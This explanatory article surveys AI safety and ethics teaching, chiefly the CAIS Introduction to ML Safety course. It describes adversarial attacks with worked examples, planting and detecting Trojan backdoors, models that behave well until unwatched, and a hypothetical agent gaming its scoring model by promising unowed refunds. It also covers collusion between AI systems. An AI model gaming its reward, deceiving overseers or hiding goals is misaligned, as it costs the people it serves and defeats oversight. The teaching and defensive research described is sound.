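# Courses and Textbooks That Teach AI Ethics, Robustness and Catastrophic Risk Together

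## Separate teaching of AI ethics and AI safety before 2022

AI ethics, the robustness of machine learning systems and catastrophic risk from AI all concern harm from AI, but universities and study groups have mostly taught them separately, to different students and from different reading lists. Since 2022, a small number of courses and one textbook have taught them as a single subject. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, produced one of these courses, the online *Introduction to ML Safety* (2022), and the textbook, Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024).

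Machine learning (ML) means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand, which makes failures hard to foresee.

AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use AI, including fairness, privacy, accountability and values. Much of it concerns present harms, such as biased decisions, privacy breaches and misinformation. A common classroom example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. The case raises the problem of defining fairness, the equal treatment of people or groups by an automated decision, because measures of it can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A lender who approves exactly the people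 who would repay gives every creditworthy applicant the same chance, but approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. To equalize those rates, the lender must reject some people who would repay or approve some who would not.

Robustness is a model's ability to behave acceptably on hostile, unusual or extreme inputs. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognize a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also lists stop signs that the car should ignore: on a shirt, on the side of a bus, on an open gate, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Each case is rare, but a mistake in any of them can kill someone. Hostile inputs, such as a malicious file that an attacker alters until the detector lets it through, are a separate difficulty.

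Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large, possibly irreversible harm to society. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which the harm would permanently end or cripple humanity's future. Teachers usually illustrate these risks with much smaller examples. In one boat-racing game, a program trained to score points scored highly without finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and rammed other boats. The fear is that a far more capable system might pursue a badly chosen goal just as persistently in the real world, where people could not start over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any goal would give such a system reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

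### What ethics courses covered

In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (February 2020), Fiesler, Garrett and Beard analyzed 115 syllabi for courses on technology ethics in general, taken from a public list to which instructors had contributed their own. They found that the topics taught as "ethics" varied widely, from privacy and bias to philosophical theories and professional conduct.

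The same three researchers then studied AI courses in *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), drawing 51 courses from that list and from an earlier review of leading US computer science programs. Of these, 31 were standalone AI ethics courses at 22 universities, and 20 were technical AI or ML courses with some ethics content at 12 universities. Two researchers read the schedules, reading lists and course descriptions, agreed on a set of categories, and counted how many of the standalone courses touched on each one.

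| Topic | Share of the 31 ethics courses | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 87% | Discrimination, COMPAS, facial analysis |
| Automation and robots | 71% | Jobs, autonomous weapons, self-driving cars |
| Law and policy | 55% | Predictive policing, European data protection law |
| Philosophy and morality | 45% | Human responsibility, morals in machines, existential threat |
| Consequences of algorithms | 45% | Filter bubbles, propaganda, targeted advertising |
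| Privacy | 32% | Cambridge Analytica, workplace surveillance |
| Future of AI | 26% | Superintelligence, the future of jobs |
| History of AI | 19% | The rise of computing, theories of intelligence |

Some ethics courses did cover catastrophe, under the topics of philosophy and the future of AI. They sometimes presented it as a debate between Elon Musk, who wanted regulation in advance, and Mark Zuckerberg, who thought Musk's fears were harmful. But about three in four courses had no "future" topic. Robustness is not in the table, but a few courses may have covered it, because the researchers dropped any topic that appeared in fewer than five syllabi.

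The percentages are rough, since a class on facial recognition might count as privacy, bias or law depending on how the instructor labeled it. Garrett and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as a ranking of importance. The crowdsourced list probably over-represents instructors who are active on social media, and a syllabus doesn't show what happened in class.

The earlier review covered nearly 200 courses in AI, ML and data science, and only 12% of the technical ones mentioned any ethics topic, even on a generous count. In the 20 technical courses that Garrett and colleagues examined, the ethics topics were mostly bias, fairness and privacy, possibly in mathematical form. Three courses taught differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Most of the 20 courses left ethics to the last two classes, and one instructor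 scheduled it only "if time allows", a phrase the study used in its title.

Ethics teaching also divides by department. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern in which engineering students learn to build systems, law students learn the regulations and social science students study the effects, with little contact between them. The paper is from September 2025, so the problem continued after the 2020 studies.

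### A reading course on catastrophic risk

Students interested in catastrophic risk could study it separately, outside ordinary degree programs. In 2021 EA Cambridge, a group in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), ran the online course AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a curriculum designed by the researcher Richard Ngo. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. By the end of 2021, the latest round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world.

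It was a large-scale reading group in which participants met weekly in groups of four to six, with a facilitator, to discuss set readings and exercises for an hour and a half. An optional opening session introduced machine learning. The first three weeks covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), how a system might acquire goals its makers did not want, and how that could end in catastrophe. The fourth and fifth weeks covered training methods, first learning from human examples and feedback, then splitting hard tasks into parts small enough for people to check. The sixth week covered interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and the mathematical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The seventh covered governance, and participants then spent several weeks on their own projects.

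Ngo expected people with a background in mathematics, computer science or ML to get the most from the course, but others could join, and the organizers grouped participants by what they already knew. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* describes its subject as the alignment problem and the main research directions for solving it. It had no week on bias, privacy or robustness to inputs such as altered stop signs, and participants could finish the course without encountering COMPAS. Many ethics courses, in turn, did not require students to learn about alignment.

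The format spread to student societies at Harvard and MIT, which, according to *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, ran a version with eight two-hour meetings and did all the reading during the sessions. The MIT group, MIT AI Alignment, still runs a course derived from it. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lists eight weeks on the trajectory of AI, evidence of misalignment, technical safety approaches and policy.

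Researchers were divided along similar lines. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety field to philosophers of existential risk such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the ethics field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Critics on the ethics side say that speculation about future disasters draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Those on the engineering side reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links in 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 were within one field. I don't think this shows that the fields were completely separate, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both.

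### An early exception in the standard textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, already covered AI ethics and AI safety together. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reported that 1,200 universities used the book. The edition of that time had a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI, which gave a paragraph or two each to worries such as lost jobs and lost accountability and also discussed the dangers of AI itself.

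The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) expanded this into a chapter, "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI". In the Global Edition, the chapter opens with the limits of AI and whether machines can really think, then turns to ethics. Lecture slides with nearly the same title, *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety*, suggest the range of topics: autonomous weapons, surveillance, fairness, trust, the future of work, robot rights and AI safety. Under safety, the slides cover unintended side effects and the "Midas problem", in which a system delivers exactly what someone asked for, with disastrous results.

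The chapter discusses biased loan decisions and runaway goals within a few pages of each other, which was unusual. It takes up only 31 of the main text's 1,055 pages (pages 1032 to 1062), or about 3%, and the ethics section accounts for 19 of those. It is also the second-to-last chapter, so a course that is running late may not reach it. The book's opening chapter adds about three pages on risks and benefits.

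Some instructors did something similar in a single class. *Societal Impacts of AI* (Lazebnik and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2019), lecture 27 of a technical AI course at the University of Illinois, covered privacy, health, jobs, bias, safety, weapons and superintelligence. At that pace, students can learn little more than that the topics exist.

### The four parts of ML safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) offered a more thorough way to connect robustness with catastrophic risk. Dan Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley. It is a research agenda, but the 2022 ML Safety course grew out of its four-part division of the field.

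**Robustness** covers rare events and deliberate attacks. **Monitoring** means detecting hazards in a model by inspecting its workings or spotting anomalous inputs and behavior. One monitoring task is calibration, which lets operators know how far to trust a model. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Another task is finding backdoors. For example, an attacker might secretly train a face-recognition lock to open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry.

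**Alignment** includes the problems of stating human values, getting a model to act on them, and choosing a measurable stand-in that still reflects them when a model is optimized for it. The boat race is an example, since points were a poor stand-in for racing well. Some of this work is machine ethics, which means building models that can represent and act on moral considerations. **Systemic safety** means reducing risks from a model's surroundings, such as weak institutions or poor cyberdefense. The paper's two main proposals there are to use ML to defend computer networks and to help leaders forecast events in a crisis.

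A footnote explains the logic with a wet floor. Hendrycks and colleagues treat risk as a product:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does on contact

Systemic safety makes hazards less common, as a fan does by drying a wet floor. Monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, as a warning sign does. Robustness is like the physical resilience that makes young adults less likely than the elderly to be seriously injured in a fall. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, but it has no counterpart in the wet floor example.

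The parts also depend on each other, which is the paper's best argument for studying them together. Suppose engineers train one neural network to score how good an outcome is, and a second to earn the highest score. The second network will tend to find inputs that the first scores wrongly, much as an attacker searches for a file that a malware detector misclassifies. Protecting the scoring network is therefore both a robustness problem and an alignment problem. Anomaly detection can help by flagging suspicious behavior for a person to check.

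Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the work would reduce both near-term and future risks. They split the four parts into twelve research problems and judge that progress on each would reduce some risk of both kinds, but they have no measurements to support this. Their priorities favor catastrophic risks. Their scale for rating a problem's importance starts at reducing the risk of catastrophes and rises to preventing permanent ones, so it has no step for a harm like a biased parole decision.

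The plan mostly leaves out ethics in the sense used in the 2020 syllabus studies. The paper lists policy, privacy, fairness and ethics as related areas that its authors "strongly support", but excludes them for reasons of scope. It briefly mentions fairness as one of the values that a model might learn.

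## Introduction to ML Safety, 2022: its plan, lectures and assignments

In August 2022 CAIS released *Introduction to ML Safety*, a free online course whose lectures, readings and homework follow the four-part division of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. CAIS director Dan Hendrycks developed the course over eight months and recorded the lectures.

*Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explains why the course was created. The course's creators considered AGI Safety Fundamentals the best conceptual overview of the field, but they didn't think a list of posts and papers alone was enough for people to start doing research. No course yet introduced safety research based on experiments with ML systems, and none had the lectures, readings and assignments a professor would need to teach it as an ordinary university class. Most existing material also assumed a reader unusually open to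 the idea of existential risk from AI, which the creators didn't want to take for granted among ML researchers.

The course's creators wrote for people who already knew deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), including undergraduates who wanted to begin research. The Center for AI Safety's course description, *Introduction to ML Safety*, lists MIT and University of Michigan courses as preparation for anyone without that background. The creators also left out research areas that didn't yet involve experiments on ML systems, which excluded much of the mathematical work that AGI Safety Fundamentals covered.

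The course description gives reducing existential risk as the aim, and the first lecture mentions possible existential hazards. But the full argument for taking this risk seriously comes only in the last of the seven sections.

| Section | Lectures | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | Written, programming |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans | Written |
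| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | Written, programming |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; Trojans; emergent behavior | Written, two programming |
| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion; machine ethics | Written, programming |
| Systemic safety | Decision-making; cyberdefense; cooperative AI | None announced |
| Existential risk | Overview; possible hazards; balance of safety and capabilities; human-AI coevolution; review | Written reflection |

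The lectures on power aversion and coevolution were not ready at the launch.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

After a review of deep learning, the course turns to safety engineering, which studies how systems such as aircraft and chemical plants fail. Lectures cover accident models and black swans, which are extreme events without precedent. The lecture on risk decomposition matters most for the rest of the course because it shows which part of risk each research area addresses.

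Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, set out the version that the course used:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

This formula is close to the 2021 one, but the hazard term now covers severity as well as prevalence, and the last term is vulnerability, or how easily the hazard does damage. A chemical company can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build its plant far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). As before, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability, but systemic safety can now reduce all three.

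The 2024 textbook has a more detailed form. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, separates the hazard's probability from its severity and adds up the results for every hazardous event *h*. This is the disaster risk equation:

Risk = Σₕ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

In an example with invented numbers, a company uses an AI agent to answer complaints and trains it to earn high marks from a second model that scores each conversation. The agent learns to earn them by promising refunds the company doesn't owe. It does this in 5% of the conversations that no employee reviews (probability), and each promise that goes through costs $200 (severity). Each month, 10,000 conversations go unreviewed (exposure), and the scoring model misses 40% of the false promises (vulnerability). With only one hazardous event to count, the monthly risk is 0.05 × $200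 × 10,000 × 0.4 = $40,000.

| Safety work | Probability | Severity | Exposure | Vulnerability | Monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $200 | 10,000 | 40% | $40,000 |
| Monitoring sends odd conversations to staff | 5% | $200 | 2,500 | 40% | $10,000 |
| A more robust scoring model | 5% | $200 | 10,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| An agent trained to be more honest | 1% | $200 | 10,000 | 40% | $8,000 |
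| All three | 1% | $200 | 2,500 | 10% | $500 |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that each measure works just as well on whatever the others let through. A false promise that looks ordinary enough to get past the scoring model may well get past the monitoring too. Hendrycks uses the equation informally, to show that reducing any factor reduces the risk and to help people find practical measures even when they can't quantify anything.

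The match between research areas and terms is fairly loose. Vulnerability normally describes whoever might get hurt, but for robustness it describes the model's own weakness to strange inputs. If a self-driving car learns to handle snow better, a pedestrian would probably say that the hazard had shrunk, not that pedestrians had become less vulnerable. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, written by an engineer, also describes the match as hard to follow.

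The equation has a larger problem with catastrophic risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend it by dividing by "ability to cope", meaning the capacity to recover afterward. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This reflects the fact that nobody recovers from extinction, but it also makes the risk infinite whether the threat's probability is one in ten or one in a billion, so the formula can't help anyone prioritize one over the other.

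The sum also requires a list of hazards, and nobody has a complete one for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), a later attempt to make such estimates systematic, treats a full list of possible harms as intractable. It instead sorts hazards into broad categories meant to be complete and fills in the details from sources such as incident databases and catalogs of cyberattacks.

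### Robustness: training against the worst case

The lecture on adversarial robustness deals with inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. Ordinary training looks for model parameters that make the average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which is on the course's reading list, use a worst-case objective instead:

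min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is an input such as a photo, *y* is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. *S* is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by no more than a small amount ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change.

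A linear classifier is the easiest model to attack by hand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one measures four features of a photo, multiplies them by the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. A photo with the features 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 scores

2(0.5) − 1(0.4) + 3(0.3) − 2(0.6) = 0.3

and the model correctly reports a stop sign. Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.1. The attacker lowers the features that have positive weights and raises those with negative ones, which gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7:

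2(0.4) − 1(0.5) + 3(0.2) − 2(0.7) = −0.5

The model no longer classifies the input as a stop sign. The score fell by 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes (8), or 0.8. The effect can be larger in photos, which have far more than four features. With 1,000 features and weights of 1 or −1, shifting each feature by only 0.01 can move the score by 10. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.3, so a model can handle random noise well and still fail against an attacker.

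*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Its fast gradient sign method computes

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and taking its sign keeps the direction but discards the size. One network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

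On a linear classifier, this single step finds the worst allowed change. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one big step can miss the worst change. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack that Mądry and colleagues studied, takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient each time, and if a step goes outside the allowed range, it moves back to the nearest allowed point. To train a more robust model, an engineer runs this attack on each batch of training images, then updates the parameters using the altered images and their correct labels. Students implement methods of this kind in the robustness programming assignment.

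Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photos in ten classes. Against attackers who couldn't see inside the network, the figures were over 95% and 64%. Resisting attacks also required much larger networks than classifying unaltered images did. Later methods have done better, but the basic idea is still to train the network against an attack.

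How much safety this provides depends partly on the attack. A low worst-case loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the model, but PGD only searches for the worst change and could miss it. The researchers restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and kept reaching similar losses. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

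The lecture also covers certified robustness, which comes with a proof. In the linear example, an attacker who can change each feature by less than 0.0375 cannot flip the answer, because 0.0375 × 8 = 0.3, the original score. Such proofs are much harder for large neural networks. The course's creators hoped that this work might one day guarantee that a model won't take a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it is in a position to do harm. That seems a long way off, because a certificate covers small changes to a known input, and a treacherous turn could happen on an unaltered input.

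Guarantees against small input changes don't apply to a snowstorm. The lecture on black swan robustness covers unusual conditions like this, which no attacker has planned, and stress tests that use blurred photos, simulated scenarios or other data unlike the training set.

### Monitoring: anomalies and confidence

Monitoring is the longest technical section, with five lectures and two programming assignments. ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer program that tried out the course, had its students analyze the objection that monitoring doesn't help with existential risk because, by the time it reveals a serious problem, the catastrophe has already happened.

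An anomaly detector tries to notice when an input differs from anything in the training data, so that a person can step in or the system can switch to something more cautious. The course teaches a simple one from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier produces one number for each class, its logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

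pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

The detector uses the largest probability as a confidence score and flags any input that scores below a threshold. For example, an animal classifier with three classes might give a photo of a cat the logits 5, 1 and 0, for a confidence of 98%. A photo of a toaster might get 2, 1.5 and 1, for a confidence of 51%. With a threshold of 70%, the detector accepts the cat photo and flags the toaster photo.

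Researchers usually grade a detector with a measure that doesn't depend on the chosen threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar photos score 0.99, 0.92 and 0.75, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.80 and 0.55. The familiar photo scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

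AUROC can be high even when most of a detector's warnings are false. For example, if 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, a detector that catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the normal inputs raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its warnings are real. Students therefore also learn AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of warnings that are real against the share of anomalies caught. AUPR takes the rarity of anomalies into account. The course also covers FPR95, the share of normal inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies.

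Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the simple detector worked surprisingly well. It reached an AUROC of 95% at telling CIFAR-10 photos from photos of scenes that the classifier had not trained on. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in its predictions was 91%. But real digits usually got even higher scores, so the AUROC was still 90%. Confidence can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still be useful for ranking. The detector did poorly when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. The AUROC was only 61% for a grammar model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on blogs.

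The detector can also fail when many classes are similar. If a model can't distinguish two nearly identical dog breeds, it may give each a probability of 50%, and the detector will flag an ordinary dog. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues) uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability, because the logits for both breeds can remain high. This score beat the original for models trained on two large image collections.

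The next lecture, on interpretable uncertainty, asks more of a confidence score. A doctor who decides whether to overrule a model needs 80% to mean 80%, and a ranking is not enough. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the shortfall by sorting predictions into bins according to confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

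expected calibration error = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its average confidence is 95%, but it gets 51 right, or 85%. In the other 40 its average confidence is 65%, and it gets 24 right, or 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

A model can have no calibration error and still be useless. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. So the lecture also teaches the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). This forecaster scores 0.21, and one who always knew the weather in advance would score 0.

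Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but far too confident, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The simplest remedy they tested, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. An engineer divides all the logits by one number, chosen to give good probabilities on a held-out set of data. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the model is 98% confident. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers this to 88%. Accuracy doesn't change because the classes stay in the same order. But the method relies on future inputs resembling the held-out data, so it may fail in the unusual situations that most worry a safety engineer.

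### Trojans and other hidden behavior

"Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data, for example by pasting a small yellow square onto a few hundred photos of stop signs and labeling them as speed limit signs. A model trained on this data classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign, but it classifies ordinary signs correctly, so the usual accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor.

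A defender can find a Trojan by reconstructing its trigger. For each label, the defender uses gradients, much as an attacker does, to search for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign that label to almost any image. If the speed limit label needs only a tiny square while every other label needs a large pattern, the model may contain a Trojan. The defender can then look for the neurons that respond to the square and remove them. Students work on detection in the section's second programming assignment.

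The course covers Trojans mainly because methods for detecting them might also help detect treacherous turns. In both cases, a model passes its tests and misbehaves later. But detecting a Trojan this way depends on guessing what kind of trigger to look for, and a model that had learned to hide its goals might respond to something much less definite than a yellow square, such as signs that nobody was checking.

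The transparency lecture covers tools for looking inside a model, such as saliency maps, which color the pixels that most affected an answer. According to *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, Hendrycks taught students that many of these tools make pictures that are fun to look at but explain little about how a model reaches its predictions.

The last monitoring lecture covers behavior that nobody programmed, including proxy gaming, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success, as the refund agent did. One proposed detector compares the model's behavior with that of a more trusted model. Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, explained that developers might need such a detector, rather than simply training on a better measure, because the better measure may be too expensive to use constantly. Asking a large group of people for their opinions is slower than running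 a reward model, so it would be valuable to detect automatically when the reward model's scores no longer match those opinions.

### How ethics enters the course

The alignment section begins with honesty. A model is truthful if its output is true, and honest if its output matches what it represents internally. A model that repeats a common myth it has learned is honest but not truthful, while one that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one to please its user is neither. The distinction matters for safety because dishonesty could hide other failures.

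Machine ethics, the other main topic, is where moral philosophy comes in. Students learn the main ethical theories and ways of training models to apply them. One method learns from comparisons. People read two scenarios, A and B, and say which is better, and the model learns to give each a score *U* so that

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices. The lecture also covers the moral parliament, in which simulated delegates for different ethical theories negotiate and vote, so that no single theory can dictate an extreme decision.

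The creators wanted ethics models to act as a check on other AI agents. An agent that planned to reach its goal by stealing would have to get past a model that classifies theft as wrong. The ethics model would have to be robust, since the agent could learn to fool it.

In the programming assignment, students use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained to make moral judgments. For example, a student might find that a model's judgment of a broken promise changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a name, and then check which words affected the score most. The exercise is useful because it teaches students to distrust these models, which can agree with people on most test questions for reasons that have little to do with ethics.

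But this material treats ethics as something for a machine to learn, and the course spends much less time on what the people who build and sell the machine owe to others. *Schedule*, a version of the course calendar from early 2023, lists 23 lectures, none of which covers fairness, privacy, law or discrimination. A student could complete every assignment without checking whether a model works equally well for different groups of people.

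The course could have included a short fairness exercise with little new mathematics. The anomaly detection lecture already teaches the false positive rate, which ProPublica compared between Black and white defendants in its COMPAS investigation. Students calculate this rate for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and they could have calculated it separately for two groups of people.

### Systemic safety and existential risk

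The first two systemic safety lectures cover forecasting and cyberdefense, the main proposals of the 2021 paper. The cyberdefense lecture covers detecting intruders and malicious programs, automatically repairing software flaws, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. The course's creators argued that better cyberdefense could keep powerful AI away from reckless or criminal users, and that misaligned systems might spread through cyberattacks.

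The third lecture, on cooperative AI, uses game theory. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Both do best by hunting the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to do so will hunt a hare instead. Several well-aligned AI systems could likewise settle for a worse outcome, so aligning each of them may not be enough. The lecture also covers the risk of collusion, since systems that cooperate well with each other could cooperate against people.

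The final section gives the arguments for existential risk and describes possible routes to it, such as AI weapons, highly persuasive AI and the permanent entrenchment of one group's values. The creators say they would rather include too many scenarios than too few. Another lecture warns safety researchers about "capabilities externalities", where a technique that makes models safer also makes them more powerful and so brings dangerous systems closer. Students learn to look for work that improves safety without much improving general ability. In the last assignment they review the whole course, and the creators encourage them to judge the arguments about AI safety for themselves.

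### Later versions and what has dated

By early 2023, CAIS had renamed the hazard analysis section "Safety Engineering" and replaced the planned coevolution lecture with one titled "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". The power aversion lecture still had slides but no recording, and only nine of the 23 lectures had written notes. Volunteers were writing the notes, and *Intro to ML Safety course notes*, a copy of their project, marks most lectures as "not started". A public run of the course, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, spread the material over eight weeks. The programming school freeCodeCamp later combined the lectures, in the same order, into a single video course, which Class Central's *AI Safety* lists in 22 parts.

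CAIS also renamed the alignment section "Control". The updated description still lists honesty, value learning and machine ethics, so the change was mostly to the label. The new name can confuse readers today because many researchers now use "AI control" for ways of limiting the damage from a model that may not be aligned. In a later eight-week syllabus, which also uses the new name, students choose two of four programming assignments, which no longer include trojan detection.

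The latest revision seems to date from about mid-2024. In June 2026, an outside index of the website's code listed the last change as almost two years old. The index had not been updated for ten months, so its records could lack a more recent edit.

The risk equation, the worst-case objective and the ways of grading a detector or a forecast are still worth learning. Many of the experiments predate the course, and most use image classifiers that pick one label from a fixed list, whereas much current safety work concerns language models that write text and take actions. Anomaly detection research has been moving toward language models. In EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update*, researchers trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. A simple detector distinguished the two behaviors with an average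 AUROC of 0.95, without needing labeled examples of either.

Attacks that alter images or poison data are now standard background. A fall 2026 seminar at Swarthmore College has students reproduce a "classical" attack, and both kinds are on its list. The seminar also teaches AI for intrusion detection, malware analysis and fuzzing, so the topics in the cyberdefense lecture are still current. The machine ethics assignment is probably the most dated, because it uses language models trained specifically to make moral judgments, and a student can now ask a general-purpose chatbot for a moral judgment and the reasons for it.

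## The course's first students and critics, 2022 to 2023

The first large group of students studied *Introduction to ML Safety* in the summer of 2022 through ML Safety Scholars, a remote CAIS program that paid students to learn machine learning and then safety. Woodside, who managed the program, described it that November in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. CAIS received over 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students, most of them undergraduates. Of those admitted, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out.

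The organizers put the program together quickly. They opened applications in May for a June 20 start, and many students had already made other summer plans. The call for applicants, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (2022), required calculus, programming and either linear algebra or statistics, but no experience with ML.

### Machine learning first, safety last

Because many students were beginners, the first five weeks covered general machine learning. Students spent two weeks on lectures from MIT and three on deep learning, mostly with lectures from the University of Michigan. Each week covered about three weeks of university lectures. The ML Safety course filled weeks six to eight, and an optional final project took two more. Students who finished everything received $4,500, and those who skipped the project received $4,000.

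All the lectures were free online, or soon would be, so the program had to offer something that students couldn't get by studying alone. Teaching assistants held 16 office hours a week and graded the assignments, and researchers gave talks. Students found the programming assignments hard but useful. The weekly discussions went less well. CAIS had too few assistants to lead small groups, and some students were in online rooms where nobody else would talk.

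The paper readings were especially popular. Students summarized published research and described a strength or weakness that the paper didn't mention. One graduate said, "I felt like I was roleplaying as a researcher."

The program also brought forward the arguments about catastrophe, which the course itself leaves mostly until the end. The ML Safety Scholars curriculum had students discussing AI's dangers from the first week, when they watched a documentary in which experts contradict each other. (CAIS raised every stipend by $4 to cover the cost.) In week five, before any of the safety lectures, they read Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

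### What the graduates reported

In a survey at the end of the program, 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. 78% reported spending more than 20 hours a week on the program, and 47% more than 30. Most said they wouldn't have taken part without the stipend, although only five gave money as their main reason for joining.

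The survey was anonymous, but graduates had to confirm on a separate, named form that they had completed it before CAIS would pay the rest of their stipend. As a result, every graduate responded, so the results aren't skewed toward those more willing to answer, but they do exclude everyone who quit. The 44 students are 70% of the graduates but only about 42% of those who started, and nobody knows how many of the dropouts would have agreed with them. Graduates also judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and there was no comparison group.

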